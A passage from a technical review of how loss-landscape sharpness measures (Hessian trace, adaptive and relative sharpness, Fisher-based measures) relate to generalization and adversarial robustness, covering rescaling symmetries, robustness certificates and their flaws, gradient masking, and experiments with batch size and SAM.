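The sharpness of the full loss is also an imperfect guide to stability in minibatch training, because each batch has its own Hessian. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) introduced Batch Sharpness, the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, and Liao and colleagues agree that this is the quantity that settles at 2/η under SGD. Oscillations in the loss alone don't show that training has reached the edge. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) notes that minibatch training can oscillate for other reasons. The exact position of the edge also depends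 on the optimizer. *The Road Taken* (2026) found systematic departures from the usual formulas across several families of optimizers.

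## Why flatness can change while the network's outputs do not

Whether a network withstands adversarial examples depends only on the function it computes from inputs to outputs. The flatness of a minimum, as measured by the Hessian, also depends on how the weights encode that function, and infinitely many settings of the weights can encode the same one. Equally robust networks can therefore differ in flatness, and anyone who claims that flat minima are robust in general has to account for this.

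### The rescaling argument

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes the mismatch between flatness and outputs precise for ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. Multiplying a hidden layer's incoming weights and any biases by α, then dividing its outgoing weights by α, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

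The Hessian does change. A weight that is α times as large must move α times as far to have the same effect, so the curvature in its direction falls by a factor of α², while the curvature for the weights that shrank rises by α². Unless the Hessian is zero, a suitable α can make its largest eigenvalue and its trace arbitrarily large. Every such minimum therefore has an arbitrarily sharp copy that is exactly as accurate and robust.

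The network f(x) = abx shows this with two weights. As in the earlier example of drift along connected minima, the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, so the minima satisfy ab = 1 and have sharpness a² + b². The weights (1, 1) have sharpness 2 and the weights (10, 0.1) have sharpness 100.01, but both compute f(x) = x, so changing the input by δ changes the output by δ. The drift along ab = 1 lowers the sharpness without changing the network's response to any attack.

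Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber looked for large connected regions of nearly constant error, but Dinh and colleagues proved that in these networks the region around every minimum has infinite volume. Keskar and colleagues measured flatness by the highest loss in a small box around the minimum. Rescaling can shrink one layer's weights until the box contains the point where they are all zero, and at that point the network gives the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues could not construct such a counterexample for a variant of this measure that searches only a random subset of directions.

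Rescaling can make any of these minima sharper, but it cannot always make them flatter. In the two-weight network, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, so a network whose output changes 50 times as fast as its input has a sharpness of at least 100. Low sharpness therefore limits how strongly the output responds to the input, although high sharpness is no evidence of fragility here. This limit depends on the squared loss and on how the network stores its weights. Weight normalization, for example, stores each weight vector as a length s and a direction v/|v|. Making v longer leaves the outputs unchanged and can bring the curvature with respect to v arbitrarily close to zero.

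Dinh and colleagues point out that sensitivity to the input also depends on units, since preprocessing the images changes the slope of the output with respect to the input. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because the attack fixes the norm and radius of the perturbation.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed adaptive sharpness in *ASAM*, which limits the change to each weight in proportion to the weight's size. Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all changes ε with ‖ε/|θ|‖ ≤ ρ, dividing weight by weight. Near a minimum, it is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries |θᵢ|Hᵢⱼ|θⱼ|. In the two-weight example, every entry of that matrix is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both points.

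Adaptive sharpness does not change when layers or single units are rescaled in ways that preserve the network's outputs. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same holds for the rescalings that normalization layers allow in ResNets and vision transformers. Reordering hidden units is another symmetry, described in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026). It leaves even the plain Hessian's eigenvalues unchanged, because it only shuffles the rows and columns.

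Transformers have a wider symmetry. An attention head multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged. Adaptive sharpness can change under this transformation. Take a model whose output is u·v, with target 1 and u = v = (1, 0). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees keeps the output at 1 and the largest Hessian eigenvalue at 2, but lowers adaptive sharpness from 2 to 1.

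Relative sharpness multiplies the squared norm of one layer's weights by the trace of the Hessian for that layer. If the layer's weights grow by α, the squared norm grows by α² and the trace shrinks by α². The measure comes from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, who call it relative flatness although larger values mean a sharper minimum. Their exact definition for a weight matrix with rows w₁, w₂, … is

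Σ (wₛ·wₜ) tr(Hₛₜ), with the sum over all pairs of rows,

where Hₛₜ holds the second derivatives with respect to one weight from row s and one from row t. With a single row, this is the squared norm times the trace.

Rescaling whole layers does not change either version, but rescaling the individual features that feed into the measured layer can. Suppose the layer has weights (1, 1), its input features are (1, 1), and the loss has unit curvature in the output. Relative sharpness is then 2 × 2 = 4. If the first feature becomes 10 and its weight 0.1, the output is still 2, but relative sharpness rises to 1.01 × 101, or about 102. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the training sample.

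The simple product has another defect in the last layer of a classifier. Softmax, the function that turns the layer's outputs (logits) into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix changes no prediction. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that such shifts can make the product arbitrarily large while the exact measure stays the same. For example, two classes with weights 1 and −1 have a squared norm of 2. Adding 1 to both weights gives 2 and 0, which doubles the squared norm. Subtracting the average row from every row removes the ambiguity. In 45 paired tests of single training steps, Opazo found that without this correction, adding the product to the training loss can push classifiers that make identical predictions towards different ones.

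Fisher-based measures compare the curvature with how strongly the predictions respond to the weights. Ahmed and colleagues use tr(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher matrix. Their proof that rescaling doesn't change this measure assumes that G is invertible. But moving along a rescaling direction changes no prediction, so G is zero in that direction and has no inverse. In the two-weight example with squared loss, G equals H at every minimum, so the measure equals 1 at all of them if we leave out the zero direction.

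In practice, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal of G, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate is only approximately invariant. With 0.01 added to each diagonal entry, the estimate is 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1).

The Fisher matrix G can also define which changes to the weights count as small. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to have a low loss even at the nearby weights where the loss is highest. *Monge SAM* (2025) describes a version called Fisher SAM, which searches over weight changes δ with δᵀGδ ≤ ρ². This limits how much the predicted probabilities change instead of how far the weights move, so it works only for models that output probabilities.

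| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | What can still change it without changing the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of H | 2 | 100.01 | Rescaling layers or units |
| Adaptive sharpness (largest eigenvalue) | 2 | 2 | Mixing directions inside an attention head |
| Relative sharpness of one layer | 1 | 1 | Rescaling single input features; for the simple product, also shifting all softmax rows |
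| tr(G⁻¹H), without the zero direction | 1 | 1 | Nothing in theory, but the usual estimates are not exact |

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) takes a more general approach, treating all weight settings related by a chosen symmetry as a single point. In the two-weight network, only the product k = ab remains, and the loss ½(k − 1)² has curvature 1. The trace still depends on how one chooses to measure distance in the reduced space. If distance were measured in 2k instead of k, the curvature would be ¼.

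### Confidence lowers sharpness

Rescaling two layers in opposite directions leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Multiplying only the last layer's weights and biases by a positive constant changes the probabilities but not the predicted labels, because the largest logit remains the largest for every input. The same adversarial perturbations therefore succeed, and robust accuracy is identical at every radius. An attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy may still find fewer of these perturbations if that gradient becomes tiny.

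The curvature of the cross-entropy can change enormously. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact formula for the last layer of a common type of image network. For one image, the trace of the Hessian is

|φ|² Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where φ is the vector of features entering the layer and pⱼ is the probability of class j. As one probability approaches 1, every term in the sum approaches zero.

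Suppose a two-class network gives every training image log-odds of 2 in favour of the correct label, which is a probability of 88%. With c = 5, the log-odds become 10 and the probability 99.995%. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 to 0.000045, so the last layer becomes about 2,300 times flatter. Relative sharpness also falls, by a factor of about 93, because the squared norm of the weights grows only 25-fold. A network can therefore become much flatter, even by a measure that handles rescaling correctly, without becoming more robust.

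Ordinary training also makes networks more confident, which has a similar effect on curvature. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked a small network's sharpness and calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, during training on CIFAR-10. On the training images, the two rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.83 for gradient descent and 0.84 for SGD. They explain this by the margin, the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit. Large margins on the training images force both sharpness and calibration error towards zero.

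Their theorem also covers the robust margin, the smallest margin an attacker can reach within a given radius. If robust margins are large and the logits are not too sensitive to the weights, the curvature must be small. But flatness does not imply robustness, because ordinary margins can be large where robust ones are negative.

One remedy is to divide the logits for each input by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. The constant c then cancels. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness with and without this step.

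### How well sharpness predicts generalization

Most tests of these measures concern accuracy or loss on new, unaltered data, not adversarial attacks. Early results favoured the invariant measures. Kwon and colleagues varied the batch size, step size, weight decay and dropout, and compared sharpness with the generalization gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for the adaptive version. For weight decay, which directly changes the size of the weights, it was −0.297 for ordinary sharpness and 0.534 for the adaptive version. Differences in scale therefore matter in ordinarily trained networks, not only in constructed examples.

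Petzka and colleagues compared 110 minima of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Relative sharpness correlated best with the generalization gap. The Fisher–Rao norm, θᵀGθ, correlated worst even though it was the only competing measure unaffected by rescaling, so invariance alone evidently does not make a measure useful.

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models and found little evidence that flatter solutions generalize better. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was near zero or negative. Among 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the error ranged from 45% to 95%. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, flatter fine-tuned versions did consistently worse on unusual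 images such as sketches. Larger step sizes gave flatter solutions but damaged the features CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset.

They then trained 200 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness predicted test error well among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but across all the networks kept, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. A simple linear model suggests why no single measure works everywhere. With a suitable scaling of the weights, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A small sum is a good sign when the true rule uses few inputs, and a small maximum is a good sign when it uses many.

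More recent results are mixed. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues and reports that it correlates more strongly with the generalization gap than other measures do, on CIFAR-10 and several other tasks. However, the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the reported correlations use whichever value gave the highest correlation. Taleghani and colleagues report a strong positive correlation for relative sharpness in convolutional networks, but their formula contains pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), so it partly measures confidence. In contrast, the networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues found to be sharper but more accurate were still sharper when measured by relative sharpness and the Fisher–Rao norm.

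Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that sharpness needs to be combined with complexity to explain generalization. They paired four measures of sharpness with four of complexity, such as the norm of the weights or of the logits. For each pair, they counted how often a network that was both flatter and simpler than another had the larger generalization gap. Suitable pairs explained the gap well in most settings, but some settings remained unexplained.

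The size of the change to the weights mattered more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. Curvature at the minimum sometimes failed where the rise in loss under larger changes, scaled to the size of each weight, worked well. Confidence may partly explain this. Multiplying the last layer by c > 1 makes the network more confident and can flatten the loss right at the minimum, but it does not alter the percentage change in that layer's weights that would flip a label.

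## From stability in weights to stability in inputs

Each layer of a network multiplies its weights by its inputs, so a change to a layer's inputs has the same effect as some change to its weights. This is the main reason to expect flatness to limit the damage from adversarial perturbations. For a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the match is exact. Adding δ to the input changes the output by w·δ, and adding v to the weights changes it by v·x. The shortest v with the same effect as δ is (w·δ)x/|x|², and its length satisfies

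|v|/|w| ≤ |δ|/|x|.

Changing an input by 1% of its length therefore has the same effect as changing the weights by at most 1% of theirs.

The linear model also shows that flatness limits the response to input changes only in combination with the size of the weights. With the squared loss, its Hessian is the average of xxᵀ, which does not depend on the weights w. If one linear model has weights 100 times as large as another's, the two are equally flat on the same data, but the first responds 100 times as strongly to the same input change.

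The matching weight change v also depends on x. Flatness limits how much the average loss rises when every example gets the same weight change, but an attack on one image corresponds to a weight change chosen for that image alone. If 5,000 examples all start with zero loss, the loss on one of them can rise by 5 while the average rises by only 0.001.

### The first-layer bound

Chao Ma and Lexing Ying extended the argument to deep networks in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. Most networks begin by multiplying the input by a weight matrix W₁, and everything that follows depends on the input only through z = W₁x. Let J be the gradient of the network's single output f with respect to z. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to W₁ is Jxᵀ, which has length |J||x|. The gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀJ, which has length at most ‖W₁‖|J|, where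 ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch a vector. Hence

|input gradient| ≤ (‖W₁‖/|x|) · |gradient with respect to W₁|.

If the loss is ½(f − y)² and the network fits every example exactly, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the gradient of f with respect to all the weights. Squaring the inequality and averaging over the training set gives Ma and Ying's bound:

average of |input gradient|² ≤ (‖W₁‖²/min|x|²) · tr H,

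where min|x| is the length of the shortest training input.

The two-weight network f(x) = abx, with b as its first layer and ab = 1, shows how much the factor in front matters. The squared input gradient is always 1, but the bound gives 1.0001 for a = 10 and b = 0.1, 2 for a = b = 1, and 10,001 for a = 0.1 and b = 10. If we replace the trace for all the weights with only the first layer's part, the bound becomes a²b² = 1, which is exact. That product is the first layer's relative sharpness, so at a perfect fit with the squared loss, low relative sharpness in the first layer guarantees a small average input gradient.

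Ma and Ying argue that ordinary training avoids extreme cases like b = 10, because gradient descent with small steps keeps neighbouring ReLU layers balanced. In a network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps and was only 2.27 after 50,000. The bound contains ‖W₁‖², which grew nearly fivefold.

They also measured the input and weight gradients in a fully connected network trained on five classes of clothing and a small convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per class and five runs for each setting. They varied the step size at a batch size of 20, and the batch size at a step size of 0.1. After 100,000 steps, the root mean squares of the two gradients were strongly correlated in both networks, although the paper gives no coefficients. Large steps and small batches made both gradients small.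 A residual network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

Part of this correlation arises because both gradients contain J. The correlation is still useful evidence that ‖W₁‖ did not vary enough between these networks to hide the relationship.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that the bound alone does not explain the correlation, because the factor ‖W₁‖²/min|x|² can vary widely. They replaced the minimum over the inputs with an average, allowed several outputs, and derived a second bound that sums the sensitivity to changes at every layer. They then trained 100 networks for each combination of dataset and design, using the squared loss. In some cases the first-layer bound was negatively correlated with the sensitivity it limits. In all of these experiments, the all-layer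 bound correlated positively with its own measure of sensitivity, and sharpness correlated positively with input sensitivity.

Chen and colleagues found a similar trend among 181 pretrained vision transformers, but only after correcting both quantities for scale by using adaptive sharpness and dividing out the size of the inputs. Some model families, such as MobileViT, did not follow the trend. They calculated sharpness with the squared loss, although the models were trained with cross-entropy, because confidence can make the cross-entropy look flat. In separate tests, relative sharpness did not correlate significantly with sensitivity.

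### From a gradient to an attack

These measurements concern the response to infinitely small input changes, and neither group attacked its networks. An attack at radius 8/255 in the maximum norm can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, for a total Euclidean length of up to 1.74. If the labels are 0 and 1, and a network outputs exactly the right label and classifies by whether the output exceeds 0.5, then ruling out a mistake using a gradient bound requires the input gradient's norm to stay below about 0.29 everywhere within the allowed radius.

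The first-layer bound limits only the average squared gradient at the training images. If the average over 5,000 images is 1, the gradient at one of them can still have a length of about 71. Ma and Ying extend the bound to nearby inputs by applying the linear argument again. Moving from a training input x to x + δ has the same effect as changing W₁ by at most ‖W₁‖|δ|/|x|. They then assume that weight changes of that size increase the gradient with respect to the weights by at most a constant factor, plus a small constant. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because a network may behave quite differently near adversarial examples.

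The guarantee is also very loose. In its simplest version, the output changes by at most 2√(nd/η) times the input change, multiplied by further constants, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of weights. For their clothing network, with 5,000 images, about 890,000 weights and η = 0.1, the factor 2√(nd/η) exceeds 400,000. Linear stability also caps the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at 2/η. At a perfect fit, this limits the squared weight gradient on any one example to 2n/η, which would reduce the factor to about 300, still far too large to exclude an attack.

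### A certificate from last-layer sharpness

Walter and colleagues instead begin at the last layer and use the cross-entropy. They split the network into a feature extractor φ and a final weight matrix w, which turns the features φ(x) into logits. For one example, the relative sharpness of the last layer is

κ = ‖w‖² · |φ(x)|² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. It is the trace formula of Taleghani and colleagues multiplied by the squared norm of the weights.

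Their argument turns an input change into a feature change, and the feature change into a weight change. Suppose φ stretches distances by at most a factor M, and the features of every input have a length of at least R. An input change of length r then moves the features by at most Mr, which is a fraction Δ ≤ Mr/R of their length. The last layer is linear, so changing w by at most Δ‖w‖ while leaving the features alone would produce the same logits. Expanding the loss ℓ in powers of this weight change gives

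rise in loss ≤ Δ‖w‖ · |∇ℓ| + ½Δ²κ + a cubic term,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to w. At a minimum they set this gradient to zero. With k classes and m features, and inputs of length at most 1, what remains is

rise in loss ≤ M²κr²/(2R²) + kmM⁶r³/(24R³).

Choosing a tolerated rise t and solving for r gives a certified radius, within which no input change should raise the loss by more than t. If the loss also stays below log 2, the predicted label cannot change. The table shows the radius for 10 classes, 512 features, M = R = 1 and t = 0.1.

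| Relative sharpness κ | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.077 |
| 0 | 0.078 |

Reducing the sharpness κ increases the radius until the cubic term dominates. As κ tends to zero, the radius approaches (R/M²)(24t/km)^(1/3). (While sharpness dominates, the inequality gives a radius proportional to 1/√κ, not to κ^(−1/3) as the paper states.) The factor M belongs to the feature extractor and can be large. With M = 10, even a network with zero sharpness would get a radius of only 0.00078. Walter and colleagues intended the bound to show how sharpness affects robustness, not to serve as a practical guarantee.

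### The missing slope

In September 2026, Opazo showed that the certificate can be false, because the gradients of different examples can cancel at a minimum of the average loss even if that point is not a minimum for each example.

The counterexample has one feature and three training examples, all at x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The average loss is lowest when the model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds is −1/3 on each example with label 1 and +2/3 on the other, so the slopes add up to zero although none is zero. Moving one of the label-1 inputs from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on that example by 0.0023. The formula's upper bound on the rise is 0.000011, less than a two-hundredth of that. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the certified radius is 0.03, yet this change of 0.01 raises the loss by more than the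 tolerated amount.

With cross-entropy, the problem remains even when a network fits its data well. If a two-class network gives the correct label probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p). Both shrink at the same rate as p approaches 1, so for a small enough perturbation, the slope contributes more to the rise in loss than the curvature does, however confident the network is. Cross-entropy never reaches an exact minimum on a single example with finite weights. The squared loss does when the fit is perfect, so this objection does not affect Ma and Ying's bound.

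Opazo measured the omitted slope term in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, moving the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the features moved by 0.1% of their length, the slope term was typically about 11 times as large as the curvature term. In all 10,240 combinations of network and image, the loss rose by more than the curvature term alone allowed. This comparison left out the cubic term of the original bound and used test images, on which training had not minimized the loss. It shows that the slope matters in real networks, but the proof that the certificate fails comes from the three-example case.

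Opazo's other objection is that adding the same vector to every row of w changes κ but no prediction. Even the common convention of fixing one class's row at zero doubles κ on average compared with rows that average to zero. This flaw is less serious for a certificate, because a larger κ gives a smaller radius, which makes the certificate needlessly cautious but not false. In ordinarily trained ResNets, the stored weights inflated κ by only 10 to 12% at first, and weight decay then removed most of the excess.

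The corrected bound keeps the slope and replaces κ with D, the largest distance between any two rows of w. If the features move by a distance ρ, then

rise in loss ≤ gρ + D²ρ²/8,

where g is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. This holds for every feature change, however large, and adding a common vector to the rows doesn't affect it. Dividing the certified feature distance by M gives a radius for the input. But the corrected bound no longer contains the sharpness at the minimum. D²/4 is the highest curvature that the last layer could produce anywhere, whatever the curvature at the image itself.

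Walter and colleagues summarize their result as "flatness implies local but not global adversarial robustness". The local claim now requires a small slope as well as small curvature. Their formula for κ and their conversion of feature changes into weight changes are still correct, and their experiments do not rely on the certificate. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have replied publicly.

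### Flat up to the decision boundary

Walter and colleagues varied sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s between 0.25 and 50. This scaling keeps the predicted labels the same, and the loss becomes flatter as s grows. They tested four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but mainly report results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack took 25 steps of length 0.001, so it moved each input a Euclidean distance of at most 0.025. The original network's accuracy under this attack was 90.33%.

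At s = 0.5, the loss on a typical image rose steadily from the first step, while at s = 50 it stayed almost constant and then shot up. Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch a basin and its end the take-off point. Across the test images, larger values of s brought the total rise in loss during the attack close to zero.

We can explain the shape with a two-class example. Suppose the log-odds of the correct label are 2 at the image and fall by 1 for each unit the features move, so the decision boundary is 2 units away. Scaling the last layer by s multiplies the log-odds by s, so at distance q from the image they are s(2 − q) and the loss is log(1 + exp(−s(2 − q))).

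| Distance moved | Loss at s = 1 | Loss at s = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.000 |
| 1.9 | 0.644 | 0.007 |
| 2 (decision boundary) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2.1 | 0.744 | 5.007 |
| 3 | 1.313 | 50.000 |

Scaling stretches the flat region almost to the decision boundary but cannot move the boundary, so the attacker needs to travel 2 units with or without scaling. The scaled network looks far more robust up to that point if we measure the rise in loss, but its labels are no harder to change. The small attack radius made the flat region look especially effective in the experiment. The network's clean accuracy was about 93%, so for most images the attack never reached the boundary.

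The corrected bound is sound here but doesn't account for the flat region. For a rise in loss of 0.1, it certifies a distance of 0.54 at s = 1, where the true distance is 0.63. At s = 50 it certifies only 0.018, although the true distance is 1.95. The bound doesn't include the distance to the boundary, so it has to allow for the highest possible curvature right next to the image.

Images where the original network was flatter tended to have wider basins, although this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Confidence is a likely explanation, because low sharpness often means high confidence, and images that a network classifies confidently tend to lie further from its decision boundary. Sharpness can then help rank the images for one network, but it need not rank different networks, because their logits may have different scales.

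Walter and colleagues also tried a stronger attack on the scaled networks, taking ten steps along the gradient within a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm. Measured robust accuracy rose from 0% at s = 1 to 93% at s = 100, closely following relative sharpness. But the adversarial images they had made at s = 1 still fooled every scaled network 100% of the time. The direct attack had failed because the loss was too flat to guide it, a problem called gradient masking, probably because the gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Measuring only accuracy under the direct attack would therefore have wrongly suggested that flatness makes networks robust.

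### Flat where the network is wrong

The same attack on unscaled networks goes well past the decision boundary. Walter and colleagues recorded the relative sharpness at each step. It rose, peaked near the boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss on the correct label kept climbing before it levelled off. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this pattern for all four types of network. On CIFAR-10, the peak came around the third step. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack still ended in flat ones.

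The formula for κ accounts for this, because the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is large when the network spreads probability across labels and small when it puts nearly all of it on one, whether or not that label is correct. In the two-class example at s = 1, the curvature and slope with respect to the log-odds are as follows.

| Position | Log-odds of the correct label | Loss | Curvature | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
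| At the image | 2 | 0.13 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| At the boundary | 0 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Far beyond it | −8 | 8.00 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |

In the far region, the curvature of the loss on the correct label vanishes, but the slope is at its steepest, about eight times as steep as at the original image. Walter and colleagues describe this region as a flat valley where gradients nearly vanish, but for this loss it is more like a straight hillside. A small change to the weights can therefore change the loss on an adversarial image more than the loss on the clean one. The trace of the Hessian measures flatness properly only where the slope is close to zero, a condition that Opazo found missing from the certificate.

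The experiment still rules out the idea that low curvature marks correct predictions. In a preliminary test, Walter and colleagues used a simple threshold on sharpness to tell clean images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy. They did not test attackers who know about the threshold and could try to stop where the sharpness looks normal. The pattern was weaker in attacks on the prompts of three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. Some prompts became sharper and then flatter, but few reached a truly flat region, perhaps because an attacker can change text only one token at a time.

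In the 2024 paper, Walter and colleagues also applied adversarial training to a WideResNet at radii from 1/255 to 8/255. Against an attack of radius 12/255, networks trained at larger radii reached their peak sharpness later, and those trained above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions until the attack ended. A longer attack at 24/255 found flat regions in adversarially trained networks too. These results are consistent with adversarial training pushing the decision boundary further from the images.

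Walter and colleagues later repeated the scaling experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with an attack that reached 20 times as far as before. The basins had the same shape but were about 20 times as wide. The trace of the network's Hessian was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. It should have been much lower than 0.6 if low curvature made the network robust. The researchers attribute the difference to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks.

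## Robustness of networks trained to different degrees of flatness

The bounds that link curvature to input changes are too loose to predict how robust a real network is to attack. The alternative is to measure robustness experimentally by training several networks on unaltered images, so that some end up flatter than others, and then attacking them all.

Ordinary networks all score about zero at the usual attack radius, so there is little to compare. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested two ResNets that recognize faces with 95% to 96% accuracy. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.031 in the maximum norm, about 8/255, neither classified any of 1,024 images correctly. Studies of flatness therefore use smaller radii, where ordinary networks still classify some images correctly. Their results also depend on how strong the attack is. A third network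 in that paper, trained with a privacy defence, kept 88.8% accuracy under the one component of AutoAttack that does not use gradients, but 0% under the full attack.

### Batch size and step size

In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) varied the batch size and measured curvature and robustness. They trained each network to a loss of 0.001 or lower, without weight decay or dropout, and attacked it with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The table shows some of their results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The attack radius is 0.01 in the maximum norm, or about 2.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

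| Batch size | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Input gradient on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.7% | 42.7% | 20.4 |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.3% | 44.8% | 21.5 |
| 512 | 16.9 | 79.3% | 25.1% | 10.4 |
| 2,048 | 80.2 | 77.3% | 16.3% | 18.1 |

From the smallest batch to the largest, sharpness rose 125-fold and accuracy under attack fell by more than half, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A second network design on CIFAR-10 and a residual network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, showed the same trend. These results are the clearest early evidence that small batches make networks both flatter and more robust.

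However, the network trained with batches of 512 had about half the input gradient of the one trained with batches of 16, yet it did much worse under attack. This does not fit the usual explanation, that flatness protects a network by making its output less sensitive to the input. If so, the gradient should grow with sharpness. The comparison isn't decisive, because the loss gradient is largest on images the network already gets wrong, and those images can dominate the measurement.

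The attack was also weak. Yao and colleagues report that a ten-step version made no difference, but an ordinary network in their test on handwritten digits kept 77% accuracy under the ten-step attack and only 60% under the one-step attack. Because the ten-step attack found fewer errors than the one-step attack, it is a poor check on the results. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between batch sizes would remain under AutoAttack.

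Ma and Ying later found that large steps and small batches reduce the input gradient, but they did not test their networks with adversarial attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that a larger step size also limits the curvature of the network's output with respect to the input. It studies the robustness of attributions, which are maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction. Low input curvature keeps these maps stable, but a small perturbation can still change the prediction if the input gradient is large. The argument applies near the end of training with plain SGD and assumes that a key factor in its bound does not fall, on average, as the step size rises.

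In adversarial training, larger batches can even improve robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that batches of 512 gave 0.88 percentage points more robust accuracy than batches of 128. Its step-size rule doubled η for the larger batches, which halved the noise scale η/B. Batch size also affects normalization and the quality of the adversarial examples made during training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

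### The SAM update

Batch size changes flatness indirectly. SAM aims at it directly by minimizing

max L(θ + v) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ,

the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. An exact search for the worst v at every step would take too long. For small ρ the loss rises fastest along its gradient, so SAM takes a single step of length ρ in that direction, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

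v = ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖, θ → θ − η∇L(θ + v).

Each SAM update requires two gradients, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. In a parabolic valley with curvature h, SAM computes the slope at x + ρ instead of x (for positive x), so it reduces the weight by an extra ηhρ, an amount that grows with the curvature.

Rescaling layers can make a network flatter without changing its response to any attack. SAM can therefore make a network more robust only by leading training to a different function.

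### How much robustness SAM adds

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) compares standard training, SAM and adversarial training on CIFAR-100. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at three radii.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | Euclidean 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 21.2% |
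| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 78.0% | 19.6% | 3.0% | 27.2% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% | 36.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 73.1% | 60.4% | 46.6% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 60.4% | 55.1% | 50.4% | 54.3% |

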